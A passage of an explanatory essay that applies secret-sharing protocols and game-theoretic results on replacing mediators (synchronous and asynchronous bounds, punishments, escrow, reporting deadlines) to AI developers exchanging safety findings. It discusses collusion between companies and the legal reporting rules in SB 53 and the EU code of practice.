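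Multiplication takes more work. Suppose A and B want to know whether they have both found a particular flaw. Each enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, so the product is 1 only if both have found it. A developer that enters 0 learns nothing about the other's answer, because the product is 0 either way.

If both enter 1 and draw the lines 1 + 2x and 1 + 4x, the three developers hold the shares 3, 5 and 7 of A's answer and 5, 9 and 13 of B's. Each multiplies its two shares, which gives 15, 14 and 29 modulo 31. These products lie on a parabola, so recovering the product of the two answers now takes three shares: 3 × 15 − 3 × 14 + 29 = 32, which is 1 modulo 31.

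Multiplying again would require more shares than three developers have. Ben-Or and colleagues therefore add one more exchange of shares after each multiplication, which turns the parabola back into a random line. This works as long as the group is more than twice as large as any coalition that might pool its shares.

Additions and multiplications are enough to express any rule that a computer can carry out in a known number of steps. For example, to release nothing until all six developers have reported, the protocol multiplies six yes-or-no answers (1 or 0) together and then multiplies every finding by the result. A rule can also include a lottery, such as one that decides who postpones a release. In Geffner and Halpern's *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, each player secretly shares a random number at the start, and the players add these numbers modulo the number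 of possible draws. The sum is perfectly random if even one of the numbers is, so a coalition can't bias the lottery.

A mediator's expertise and access are harder to replace. Developers can compare reports through a joint calculation, but the calculation can't search a developer's test logs or try out an attack. The audits that would deter developers from hiding findings still require an outsider.

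### Correcting lies or only noticing them

The example so far assumes that everyone follows the protocol. Suppose C announces 16 instead of 15 at the end. The three sums no longer lie on a line, so A and B know that something is wrong. But each pair of sums fits a different line, and the three lines give totals of 20, 4 and 18. A and B cannot prove which total is right.

With a fourth developer, the group could identify the false sum, because the three honest sums would lie on one line and the false one would not. In general, keeping inputs secret from a coalition of k requires polynomials that take k + 1 shares to recover. To correct k false shares, the group needs 2k more shares, which means at least 3k + 1 players. To detect that some shares are false, it needs only k more, or at least 2k + 1 players.

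If the players can only notice a lie, they need some way of making the liar regret it. That is the purpose of a punishment strategy. Threats may not work on the t players with unknown aims, however, so the protocol always has to correct their lies. Otherwise a single saboteur could end the exchange for everybody. The inputs must also stay secret from all k + t potential conspirators together. Without a punishment, the number of players therefore has to exceed

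$$(k+t) + 2(k+t) = 3k+3t,$$

and with one it has to exceed

$$(k+t) + 2t + k = 2k+3t.$$

A developer might also cheat in the first stage by handing out shares that don't fit any polynomial of the right kind. Ben-Or and colleagues let the recipients check for this without learning the secret. In one version, the developer shares several extra random polynomials, then publishes mixtures of these with the original, using multipliers that the recipients choose. If a recipient's shares don't fit the published mixtures, it complains.

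The 1988 paper was a short conference version that left out many details. Asharov and Lindell (2011) supplied the complete argument in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*.

These checks detect cheating on the protocol but not false inputs, which are also a problem with a mediator. The only protection against false inputs is that the original equilibrium gives developers no reason to submit them.

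### How many developers it takes

Abraham and colleagues give the following bounds for messages that arrive within known rounds. Without deadlines, the group has to be larger.

| Number of players | What else they need | Result | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | Fixed in advance |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a (k+t)-punishment strategy | Exact | Random, with an average that doesn't depend on payoffs |
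| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast | Approximate | Fixed in advance |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | Random, with an average that can depend on payoffs |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | Random, with an average that can depend on payoffs |

"Approximate" means that a coalition may still gain a little by deviating, but the players can make that possible gain as small as they like. A (k+t)-punishment strategy lets everyone outside a group of k + t players leave that group worse off than in equilibrium, whatever the group does. Payoffs matter in that row because the players have to choose safeguards strong enough for what is at stake.

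Broadcasting a message means sending it so that all recipients know they have received the same one, which stops a liar from telling different players different stories. Combined with checking numbers like those described for secret sharing, broadcasting lets an honest majority identify false shares and continue without a punishment.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1987 how a player can use cryptography to attach to each message a proof that it has followed the rules, without revealing its secrets. The other players can treat a message without a valid proof as if it had never been sent. Encryption also keeps a player's input hidden even if all the other players collude.

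The players still have to know whose proofs and signatures they are checking. A public-key infrastructure is a directory, accepted by all players, that links each one to the key for verifying its signatures. Without one, a malicious player could give different keys to different players. The players can set up this directory themselves only if n > k + 3t.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a directory shifts trust from the mediator to something else, but they expect many groups to find the replacement easier to trust. That seems right for AI developers, because six well-known companies could exchange keys at a single meeting, which is a much smaller step than giving an outsider all their findings. Among the cryptographic bounds, n > k + t therefore matters most to these developers.

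Both cryptographic bounds assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI in December that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography, though not in the newer post-quantum standards.

Even with cryptography, the players still need patience. A coalition of half the players or more can learn the result and then stop the others from recovering it. The protocol must therefore hide which round is decisive, as the mediator's lottery does, or release the result so gradually that nobody gets far ahead. Abraham and colleagues prove that, for some games, the average number of rounds has to grow with what a cheat stands to gain and, without a punishment strategy, also as the players reduce the permitted gain from cheating.

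### Groups of three to seven

The next table gives the largest k that each bound allows. "None" means that the bound doesn't cover even one self-interested deviator.

| Players | Unaided, t = 0 | With punishment, t = 0 | With cryptography, t = 0 | Unaided, t = 1 | With punishment, t = 1 | With cryptography, t = 1 | With cryptography and key directory, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 1 | 2 | None | None | None | 1 |
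| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None | None | None | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | None | None | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Three developers can't replace a mediator unaided, even if nobody colludes. Six can, but only if they expect no coalitions. The group needs at least seven developers to withstand either a coalition of two or one self-interested deviator alongside one unpredictable player.

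The t = 1 columns apply only if the exchange with a mediator is already 1-immune, so they are relevant to statistics and to findings that several developers made independently, but not to unique findings.

Cryptography seems like the obvious choice for a small industry. If six developers replace the mediator with cryptography, the rule that all must report still withstands every coalition it withstood with the mediator. Cryptography doesn't help the contributors-only rule, which can't withstand coalitions of two even with a mediator.

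Underestimating the size of coalitions is also more dangerous without a mediator. If six developers had no mediator and prepared only for single deviators, they would share their inputs using random lines, like those of A, B and C. Any two could then combine their shares and read every input, including findings that the rule would never have released to them. With a mediator, two colluding developers would see only what it had sent them.

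### Why three players can fail

For each bound, Abraham and colleagues found games in which no protocol succeeds with fewer players, though smaller groups may still succeed in other games. Most of the proofs rely on Byzantine agreement, the problem of the general and the soldiers who may include traitors.

In a weak version of that problem, every player starts with a 0 or a 1, and all honest players must settle on the same number. If there are no traitors and everyone starts with the same number, they must settle on that number. Suppose some protocol lets three players, A, B and C, meet these requirements despite one traitor. Now imagine a large ring made of many copies of each player, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. Every copy follows the protocol honestly and talks only to its neighbours. The copies in one half of the ring start with 1, and the rest start with 0.

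Any two neighbours see exactly what they would see in an ordinary three-player run where the third player is a traitor imitating the rest of the ring, so they must agree. This holds for every pair of neighbours, so the whole ring must agree. But players deep inside the first half are too far from any 0 to hear of one before they decide, so they choose 1. Players deep inside the other half choose 0 for the same reason. This is a contradiction, so the protocol can't exist. The full proof also covers protocols that use randomness and have no fixed end.

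Players in a game cheat only if it benefits them, unlike the traitors in this problem, who cheat by definition, so Abraham and colleagues built a game in which breaking an agreement is profitable. Each of three players receives a random bit and declares itself good or bad. Good players also choose 0 or 1. They succeed if at least two of them choose the same number and, when their bits are equal, that number matches their bits. The good players who chose it then get 1 each and everyone else gets 0. If they fail, the bad players get 16 each and the good players get 0.

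A mediator makes this easy. It collects the bits and announces the majority, everyone declares itself good, and each player gets 1. A player who deviates can't prevent the other two from agreeing, so it gains nothing. Without the mediator, under every protocol some player can make the agreement fail with a probability of at least one in six. That player can declare itself bad and expect at least 16/6, or about 2.7, which is well above 1. The other players can't deter it, because this game has no punishment strategy.

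The same argument extends to larger groups if we divide the players into three blocs of at most k + t members and treat each bloc as one player. For this purpose, six developers who fear coalitions of two are no better off than three who fear a single deviator.

A joint decision among developers could have a similar structure. For instance, if they have to announce a shared flaw on the same day, a developer might profit when one rival announces early and another is unprepared.

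### No fixed last round

With a punishment strategy, three players can replace a mediator, but in some games they can't guarantee that they will finish by a fixed round. Abraham and colleagues show this with a game in which each player must end by naming a secret that is either 0 or 1. If all three are right, they each get 1. A player who is wrong gets −3, and a player who is right gets 2 if anyone else is wrong. A player who has to guess averages at most −0.5, so ending the exchange early works as a punishment.

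Suppose the protocol always finishes within ten rounds. Then there is a last round in which some player, say A, still has something to learn. In that round, one of the others can send A a message that fits the wrong answer. The liar receives everything it needs in the same round, so it never gets less than 1, and it gets 2 whenever A is misled. The others can no longer threaten to stop, because the exchange is already over.

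Halpern and Teague ruled out fixed endings only for strategies that survive the repeated removal of dominated strategies. In this range of group sizes, a fixed ending is incompatible even with Nash equilibrium. The average number of rounds can still be small, because the only requirement is that players can't predict which round will be the last. For six developers, the restriction applies to the protocol that uses a punishment to resist pairs of defectors, so they couldn't guarantee to their staff or a regulator that it will finish within, say, ten rounds.

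The result also exposed a mistake in earlier work. In the early 1990s, Forges and Bárány had shown that four or more players can replace a mediator when nobody colludes. In 2003 Ben-Porath introduced the idea of a punishment and argued that three players are then enough, and Heller extended this to coalitions. But Ben-Porath's protocol had a fixed number of rounds, so it can't work for every game with three players. Ben-Porath's claim about Nash equilibrium was still right, as Abraham and colleagues showed with a protocol that has no fixed limit on rounds. Ben-Porath later repaired the proof for four or more players.

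The 1988 protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues already covered more than the results of Forges and Bárány, because it also withstands coalitions. It contains no payoffs, so its relevance to game theory only became clear later.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Geffner and Halpern give the example of a player who threatens to destroy the world unless paid a dollar. Paying is a Nash equilibrium because the threat is then never tested. A sequential equilibrium rules this out by requiring each player's plan to be the best available at every point in the game, even after someone has deviated, given that player's beliefs about what has happened.

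Geffner and Halpern prove that n > 3k is enough for this stricter standard as well. Four players are therefore enough when only one may deviate, whereas an earlier result by Gerardi required five. The stricter standard is harder to meet because a coalition that receives a rule-breaking message may conclude that the other players are in disarray and that it can now gain by deviating too.

The proof assigns coalitions beliefs that keep them from abandoning the protocol. Every coalition assumes that it alone has received false messages and that the outsiders have been honest with each other. Since the outsiders could then finish the computation without it, the coalition has nothing to gain by quitting. Geffner and Halpern call these beliefs paranoid. A sequential equilibrium requires only that beliefs be consistent with the rules of the game, and these are, but a real company that received garbled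 data might well suspect a more general failure.

This result covers groups that are large enough to correct lies. In smaller groups that rely on punishment, Abraham and colleagues' protocol may require players to hurt themselves to punish a cheat. Ben-Porath avoided this problem by requiring the punishment itself to be a Nash equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues expected that the same requirement would make their own protocol a sequential equilibrium, but they hadn't checked the details.

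### What developers could threaten

The simplest threat is to stop sharing. In the six-developer example, each developer gets 10 from a full exchange. If the other four developers stop sharing after a pair has cheated, neither member of the pair can get more than 3, the value of its partner's finding. It is also a Nash equilibrium for no one to share, so this threat meets Ben-Porath's standard.

But the four honest developers get nothing in the silent equilibrium. Any two of them could gain 2 each by resuming the exchange between themselves, and all four could get 6 each. They would do better to exclude the two cheats and continue, which would punish the cheats just as much.

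To punish cheaters, developers have to know who cheated. If six developers want to keep their inputs secret from any two of them, they have to split each input into shares that are points on a parabola. Two developers who send false shares can choose them to lie on a second parabola with two of the honest shares. Each parabola then passes through four of the six shares, and the honest developers can't tell from the shares which parabola is the true one. They would know that somebody had cheated, but they might have to stop sharing with everyone, including each other. Signed messages would help to identify the cheaters, so cryptography makes punishment more precise as well as less necessary.

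Other credible threats would directly make the world less safe. In the RAND model of two countries racing to build AGI, a country could punish cheating by accelerating. With a shared cost of 30, this threat is credible because accelerating together is a Nash equilibrium. But carrying it out would cut each country's payoff from 60 to 30 and make a disaster more likely.

Developers might prefer a punishment unrelated to safety, such as publishing proof of the misconduct or ending a commercial partnership. Publishing proof would do little harm to the honest developers and wouldn't deprive anyone of a safety warning, but it would only work if outsiders could verify the evidence and if customers or regulators cared. A deposit that developers forfeit if they cheat would be more reliable, but somebody would have to hold the money and decide when to keep it, so the developers would again need a kind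 of mediator.

The choice matters mainly because systems fail. If everyone follows the protocol, nobody ever carries out the punishment. But if each of the six developers misses 5 percent of rounds, as in the earlier example, a protocol that treats every missing message as cheating will almost certainly punish innocent developers within ten rounds.

For an exchange of statistics, the developers could set t at 1 and tolerate one missing participant. They would then punish by mistake in about 3 percent of rounds, and the chance of at least one mistaken punishment over ten rounds would be 28 percent. However, they could no longer resist pairs of deviators, only single ones.

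Developers could also choose a milder punishment. As long as coalitions contain fewer than half the players, Abraham and colleagues' 2006 protocol can make up for a weak threat by using larger checking numbers. Suppose a cheat's payoff could be at most 15, and the punishment lowers it only from 10 to 9. Arithmetic modulo any prime above 11 is then enough to deter the lie.

A mild punishment adds more rounds when coalitions are larger, and each round is a complete joint computation. With the same payoffs, the lottery would take at least six rounds on average, compared with fewer than two if the punishment lowered a cheat's payoff to 3.

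Six developers could therefore keep warning everyone, including suspected cheats, about ongoing attacks, and threaten to suspend only the less urgent part of the exchange. That threat would still be credible against pairs of defectors. It would discourage them from sending false shares but not from concealing a finding, because the protocol cannot detect concealment.

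## What changes when messages have no deadline?

The protocols that replace the mediator run in rounds. Every message arrives before the next round begins, so the other developers know when one has failed to send a message. Companies rarely exchange information this way. A developer that hasn't reported a finding may still be investigating, waiting for its lawyers, or withholding the report, and outsiders can't tell which. Computer scientists call a system asynchronous if every message eventually arrives but nobody knows a limit on the delay.

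The mediator's lottery for releasing a secret fails when messages have no deadline. In the lottery, the players send each other their numbers at the same moment, and everyone stops for good if a number is missing. Suppose the players need every number to recover the secret. Without deadlines, player 3 can wait for the others' numbers and compute the result before sending its own. If the round is a dummy, player 3 sends its number late, and the others carry on because they can't tell whether the delay was deliberate. If the round is real, player 3 has the secret and never sends its number. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 60 for certain instead of 6, however rare the real rounds are.

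### The scheduler

Abraham and colleagues extended their theory to this setting in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, presented in 2019. Their model adds a scheduler, the environment's rule for deciding who moves next and when each message arrives. At each turn, the scheduler picks a player and delivers some, all or none of the messages on their way to it. That player reads them, does its calculations, and may send messages or make its move in the underlying game. The scheduler must keep giving turns to every player still in the game and must eventually deliver every message, but there is no limit on how long delivery can take.

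The model could instead assign a probability to each possible delay, which would make ordinary Nash equilibrium applicable. Abraham and colleagues avoid this because such probabilities are notoriously hard to estimate. A developer would have to know, for example, how likely a rival's legal review is to take more than three weeks. They use **ex post equilibrium** instead, which requires a strategy profile to be an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does. For coalitions, the earlier condition for k-resilience now has to hold for every scheduler $\sigma_e$ as well:

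$$u_i(t_K, (\tau_K, \sigma_{-K}), \sigma_e) \le u_i(t_K, \sigma, \sigma_e) \quad \text{for at least one } i \in K.$$

The same strategies can lead to different outcomes under different schedulers, so implementation also needs a new definition. A cheap-talk profile implements a mediator profile if both have the same set of possible outcomes as the scheduler varies. Meeting this definition can take a very long exchange, because the cheap talk must reproduce every outcome that some pattern of delays could have caused with the mediator. A weaker version requires only that every outcome of the cheap talk could also have occurred with the mediator. That seems sufficient for developers, who would lose little without the outcomes that only strange delays produce.

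Ex post equilibrium rules out some natural arrangements. In an example from *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, every player sends the mediator an empty message, and the player whose message arrives first wins a prize. This is not an ex post equilibrium, because a player gains by sending two messages if the scheduler gives priority to anyone who does so.

Abraham and colleagues prove that in a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with k of at least 1, a player's expected payoff can't depend on the scheduler. If it did, the player could gain by signalling to a scheduler that responds with more favourable delays. The scheduler can't read messages, but it can count them, so a player can signal by sending itself a few empty ones. A reward for the first developer to report a shared flaw would therefore violate this condition.

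This standard is reasonable even though ordinary networks don't respond to secret signals, because it also covers delays that conspirators cause themselves. A developer can't assume that every delay is accidental if a competitor runs its cloud servers or an intruder has entered its network.

### When the exchange never finishes

Without deadlines, players can deadlock, waiting forever for a message that nobody has sent. They can also keep talking forever without acting. Payoffs depend on everyone's actions in the underlying game, so the model has to specify what happens to a player that never acts.

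One solution is for the rules of the game to set a default move in advance. This move can depend on the player's type but not on anything the player has heard. For example, developers could agree not to release a new model if the safety exchange about it never finishes.

The other solution, which Aumann and Hart proposed in 2003, lets each player leave a kind of will, which an executor carries out if the talks never end. The will can depend on every message the player has received. A developer could deposit an encrypted finding with an escrow agent and instruct the agent, if the exchange fails, to disclose it to the other depositors, disclose it to a government agency or keep it secret.

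Abraham and colleagues consider each approach reasonable in different situations. Wills make sense if somebody can carry them out. A default move is more natural in a problem like that of the general and the soldiers, because a soldier whom a traitor has delayed until the battle is over shouldn't still get to attack.

The escrow agent's instructions affect whether a developer gains by stalling, just as the mediator's release rule affects whether it gains by withholding. Suppose five of the six developers deposit their findings and F never does. F benefits from stalling if the agent then sends the findings to everyone, or if the agent sends them only to the depositors and one of them leaks them to F. If the agent releases nothing, F doesn't benefit, but the five depositors don't receive each other's warnings either. Of these instructions, releasing nothing therefore discourages cheating most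 but is the worst for safety once an exchange has failed.

Escrow is also harder in practice than in the theory, where the executor acts at the end of an infinitely long conversation. A real escrow agent needs a date or some other sign that the exchange has failed, so the developers would have to agree on a deadline.

### Threats left in a will

Players can use their wills to punish whoever stalls the exchange. Abraham and colleagues found that this can fail if players learn too much during the exchange. Suppose seven players can each play 0, 1 or PASS, and up to two of them may collude. If three or more pass, everyone gets a payoff of 1.1. Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if nobody plays 1, 2 if nobody plays 0, and 0 if some play 0 and others play 1.

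The mediator tosses a coin and tells everyone to play 0 or everyone to play 1, for an average payoff of 1.5. If the exchange stalls, the players pass, as specified in their wills. This looks like a punishment because the payoff from passing is 1.1, which is less than 1.5.

Now suppose the mediator first sends each player a scrambled hint about the coin. One hint alone is useless, but certain pairs can work out the result by combining theirs. If the result is 1, the pair carries on and gets 2. If it is 0, carrying on would give the pair only 1, so it stalls and gets 1.1. The pair's average rises to 1.55, so the stalling that was meant as a threat now benefits it.

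The solution is for the mediator to send only the final instruction. Abraham and colleagues prove that players can always replace a mediator that leaks hints with one that doesn't, without losing robustness. An exchange of findings should therefore avoid progress reports. If two colluding developers learned that the first four findings concerned software they don't use, they might see little reason to let the exchange finish.

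A punishment also needs enough players to carry it out, and players who have already finished and acted can't take part. In larger groups, the players can solve this by announcing when they are ready and waiting until enough others have done the same before they act. Then either all the honest players finish or none do.

### How large the group has to be

The bounds for asynchronous exchanges follow from counting shares. Let m = k + t be the largest number of players who might conspire. Up to m players may never answer, so the others must be able to finish without them. But the silent players may be honest and just slow, while m of the players who did answer are conspirators who sent false shares.

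To rule out any error, a player waits for 2m + 1 shares that fit the same polynomial. At most m of them can be false, so at least m + 1 are true, which is enough to determine the secret. The group must therefore have 2m + 1 members left after subtracting m who are silent and m who lie:

$$n \ge m + m + (2m + 1) = 4m + 1.$$

That is the same as n > 4k + 4t. Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich showed in 1993 that a group of this size can carry out any joint computation in an asynchronous network.

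Accepting a small chance of error reduces the number of players required. Players can use checking numbers to expose nearly all false shares, so m + 1 true ones are enough, and the total falls to 3m + 1. A punishment also gives the k self-interested players a reason to answer. Only the t players with unknown aims might then stay silent, so t replaces the first m in the sum. The table gives the bounds and the smallest group that satisfies each.

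| Bound | Result | Punishment | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 2, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | Exact | None | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Small error ε | None | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| n > 3k + 4t | Exact | (k+t)-punishment in wills | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Small error ε | (2k+2t)-punishment in wills | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The punishment can also be a default move instead of a will. Both bounds with a punishment assume that the players know the payoffs.

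Six developers satisfy every bound if the only danger is one self-interested deviator. They satisfy only the last bound if they also want to tolerate one player with unknown aims, or if they instead want to resist pairs of defectors. In both of these cases, two developers would have to be able to punish the other four.

The punishment has to be so strong because a group of six can't ensure that its honest members finish together. When the exchange stalls, up to two of the four honest developers may already have acted, so the punishment has to work even if only the other two carry it out. With deadlines, six developers could get an exact result, and all four honest ones could punish the two defectors.

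In the running example, the threat of refusing to share is just strong enough. Suppose the six developers use the rule that all must report, and want to resist pairs of defectors. If two developers share nothing, each of the other four can get at most 9, even if its three companions give it their findings and receive nothing in return. A full exchange gives each developer 10. If a developer lost 1.2 instead of 1 for each rival that obtained its finding, a full exchange would give it only 9, and the threat would no longer work.

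Six developers that exchange messages in rounds can use cryptography to resist much larger coalitions than they could without it, but Abraham and colleagues left open how much cryptography helps when messages have no deadline. A signature that proves who sent a message can't prove that somebody never sent one.

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* extends the exact result to sequential equilibrium, which rules out threats nobody would carry out. If all deviators are self-interested, n > 4k is enough, so six developers can protect themselves against one. The protocol requires anyone who has lied to send the correct message before finishing, so a player that has received nonsense can still expect to complete the exchange if it waits, and has no reason to give up.

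### How a slow player makes a lie possible

*Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that the bound of 4k + 4t can't be lowered in general. Part of the proof uses four players who each have a 0 or a 1 and want to know which is more common, with ties counting as 1. One player may be dishonest, and another may be so slow that the rest have to decide without it.

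Suppose player 4 is slow and player 3 has a 1. If player 1 has a 1 and player 2 has a 0, or the reverse, the three active players should settle on 1. Geffner and Halpern prove that players 1 and 2 can have exactly the same conversation with each other in both cases, because the protocol keeps their numbers secret.

Suppose all four players have a 0, but player 3 is dishonest. It talks to player 1 as if player 2 had a 1, and to player 2 as if player 1 had a 1. Players 1 and 2 each see what they would have seen in one of the honest cases, so both settle on 1. A mediator would never make this mistake, because even if it heard from only three players and player 3 lied, it would count two 0s and one 1. Player 4 could expose the trick, but the others can't wait for player 4's messages.

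The trick works only if the right conversation occurs, which may be very unlikely, so four players can still manage if they accept a small error. Geffner and Halpern construct a game in which players profit from deceiving the others or learning their secrets. They did not settle whether the bound of 3k + 4t is also the lowest possible.

### The report that never arrives

Keeping the mediator prevents tricks with false shares, but a mediator still can't tell a slow developer from a silent one. If one of the six developers may stay silent forever, the mediator must be willing to act on five reports. The mediator in Abraham and colleagues' construction waits for even fewer, only n − k − t reports, which is four out of six when k and t are both 1.

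The missing report may come from an honest developer, and it may be the most important one. Suppose five developers report findings that are each worth 3 to a rival, while a sixth, F, is still confirming signs of an attack on all six. A warning about the attack would be worth 20. The mediator releases the five findings without the warning, and each contributor gets 12 from the other four. Serious findings probably take longer to confirm and to clear with lawyers, so they are more likely to be missing.

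Missing reports also make it easier for liars to outvote honest developers. Suppose all six developers know whether a new capability is dangerous, and two of them lie about it. With six reports, the mediator can believe the majority of four. If it has to act on four reports, the two missing ones may both be from honest developers, which leaves two true reports and two false ones.

The mediator can wait for everyone to report if staying silent is bad enough for the players. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves this for games with a punishment that is itself a k-resilient equilibrium. If anyone fails to report, the mediator sends nothing, and all the players carry out the punishment. The rule that all six developers must report works in much the same way, because a silent developer doesn't get the others' findings. It works as long as all six want those findings.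 But if one goes bankrupt, falls under an attacker's control or receives a court order not to report, the other five wait forever.

A more practical mediator could pass each report on to contributors as it arrives. Late findings would still reach everyone, and each developer would eventually get 10, however long the delays. This rule lies outside the model of Abraham and colleagues, where each player makes only one move in the underlying game, while a real developer can repair one flaw today and another next week.

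However, passing on reports early gives colluders a new way to cheat. Suppose C reports first, and A, which has also reported, tells its partner B what C found. B then submits the same flaw as its own discovery. The report is true, so it passes any test, and B receives the pool without revealing its own finding. If A and B then swap their real findings, B gets 14 instead of 10. The leak is also harder to trace because A has leaked only one finding instead of the whole pool.

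B copying C's report resembles a trick in online auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A seller who sees a new highest bid can insert a fake one just below it to raise the price. If all bids arrived at once, the seller would have to guess how high to make the fake bid. Similarly, the mediator could prevent copying by collecting everyone's reports before releasing any, but it would then have to wait for the slowest developer or set a deadline.

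### The value of learning first

The theorems for asynchronous exchanges don't account for the value of time. Messages may arrive in any order, but Abraham and colleagues assume that the underlying game is played once and that all players move simultaneously. Payoffs depend on what the players do, not on when they learn something. If developer A receives a warning on Monday and developer B receives it on Friday, their payoffs are the same as if both had received it on Friday, as long as they take the same actions.

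Among real rivals, A could use those four days to repair its product first and advertise the fact, or to exploit the flaw against B. If the model included this advantage, payoffs would depend on the scheduler, and a player could again gain by signalling for more favourable delays. The exchange would then no longer have a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, by the same argument that ruled out the prize for the first message, so the theorems apply only if a head start has no value.

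The mediator can send every developer an encrypted copy of the pool, allow plenty of time for delivery, and then publish the short key that decrypts it. Developers that watch for the key can then read the findings at almost the same moment.

The developer that made the discovery still has an advantage, because it can use its finding from the first day. It can also delay its report without looking dishonest. When all six developers must report before the mediator releases the pool, a developer that expects a rival to be slow has no reason to hurry. If several developers expect this of each other, they may all wait.

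### Setting a deadline

The obvious response is a timeout, after which the mediator treats a missing report as a refusal. Deadlines make sense if the system is partially synchronous, which here means that message delays have an upper limit. Players who know the limit can organise their messages into rounds again.

Even then, they lose some of the protection of simultaneous messages. As *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* points out, players may be able to read others' messages before sending their own. In the lottery, a player could still wait until just before the deadline, see whether the round is real, and then decide whether to send its number.

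The deadline for findings would have to allow time for investigation and legal review. A short deadline excludes honest developers, while a long one leaves everyone exposed to the flaw. Suppose each developer independently takes ten days on average to prepare a report, with the same chance of finishing each day until it is done. The chances of receiving the reports in time would be as follows.

| Deadline | All six reports arrive | At least five arrive |
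|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 22% | 60% |
| 30 days | 74% | 97% |
| 60 days | 99% | More than 99.9% |

With a 15-day deadline, the mediator would wrongly treat at least one honest developer as a defector in 78 percent of exchanges. If it responded by expelling developers, it would soon have none left. A 60-day deadline would avoid nearly all of these mistakes but would be useless against an attack already under way.

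The mediator could ask for a brief warning within a few days and a full report later. This would help honest developers that need more time and give the others a chance to take precautions. But a developer that found something and hasn't reported it would still look the same as one with nothing to report.

### Deadlines in law

Some developers already have to meet legal deadlines. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), companies have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if they think someone is in imminent danger of death or injury.

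The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for the companies that sign it to report serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a limit of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories must also update their reports regularly, which fits the idea of a quick warning followed by details.

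These rules give developers some common timing, but not common rounds. California's 15-day period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and the European periods begin when it becomes aware of one. If A discovers a problem on 1 March and B discovers the same problem on 20 March, A has until 16 March to report it in California and B has until 4 April. On 17 March, a mediator that has heard only from A can't tell whether B is unaware of the problem, is still within its deadline or has decided to say nothing.

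A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the period as 15 days from the incident itself. That date would be easier for outsiders to check, but a developer could miss the deadline before it knew anything had happened.

The deadlines also cover too little. They apply to incidents, so a flaw that a developer finds in its own tests may fall outside them if it hasn't caused harm. The reports go to public authorities, not to rivals, although developers could agree to send the mediator a copy at the same time. And few companies may be subject to the same rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to be covered by the Californian deadlines as of 26 January 2026.

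SB 53 also requires the largest developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments every quarter. These submissions could work more like a round if all the developers filed on the same dates, because a missing summary would be visible even when nobody had discovered an incident. But in January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to have this duty.

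## What if the mediator itself fails or cannot be trusted?

The theorems allow k developers to collude and t others to do anything, but neither number includes the mediator, because it isn't a player. The theory assumes that the mediator follows its rule, keeps secrets and has no interests of its own, but a real mediator would have staff, servers, funders and a legal address.

If the mediator fails, the exchange can lose k-resilience, t-immunity or confidentiality. Confidentiality here means that nobody learns more from the reports than the mediator's rule allows.

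### Leaks, favours and court orders

In the example of the six developers with one finding each, the mediator releases nothing until all six have reported. If the mediator is honest, full sharing gives everyone 10 and withstands coalitions of up to five. Suppose an intruder in the mediator's systems sends B the other five reports before B has submitted its own. B can then get 15 by staying silent, while the others get −1 each because B has their findings and the mediator never releases the pool. The loss of confidentiality therefore also destroys k-resilience, even for k = 1. If B can check for stolen reports before the deadline and submit its own finding only when there are none, any chance of a leak, however small, makes waiting profitable.

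If an intruder can also change the mediator's messages, t-immunity no longer holds. One developer's false attack count may barely change the median of all the developers' counts, but this doesn't help if the mediator announces a false median.

A mediator that favours one of its funders has in effect joined that funder's coalition, and it knows more than any other member. If it excuses A from reporting and fills the gap in the pool with an invented finding, A gets 15 and the others get 7 each. Confidentiality may still hold, since A sees only what the rule would have given it anyway. But k-resilience fails, because it protects only against coalitions of developers, and A needs no other developer if the mediator helps it. Smaller favours, such as sending A the pool a few days early, would be very hard to prove.

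An analyst who leaves the mediator for a job at A takes little of value if the mediator has already sent every finding to every member. A can still learn whatever the mediator held back, such as who made each finding, the figures behind a published total, or the attack details left out of a warning. Rules that withhold more from members to limit leaks therefore give the mediator's staff more to leak. The exchange loses confidentiality when the analyst moves, and it also loses k-resilience if the analyst does A favours beforehand in the hope of being hired.

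A court or government that orders the mediator to hand over its files also breaks confidentiality. Such an order doesn't affect t-immunity unless it requires the mediator to suppress a warning. Fear of such orders can reduce k-resilience before anyone issues one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if members fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm or legal liability. Suppose each report to the mediator carries an expected legal cost of 3, while private swaps carry none. Full sharing is now worth 7 to each developer. Five developers who leave together and swap among themselves still get 8 each, so the exchange resists only coalitions of up to four. If the expected cost is 7, it resists only pairs.

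### What to trust instead

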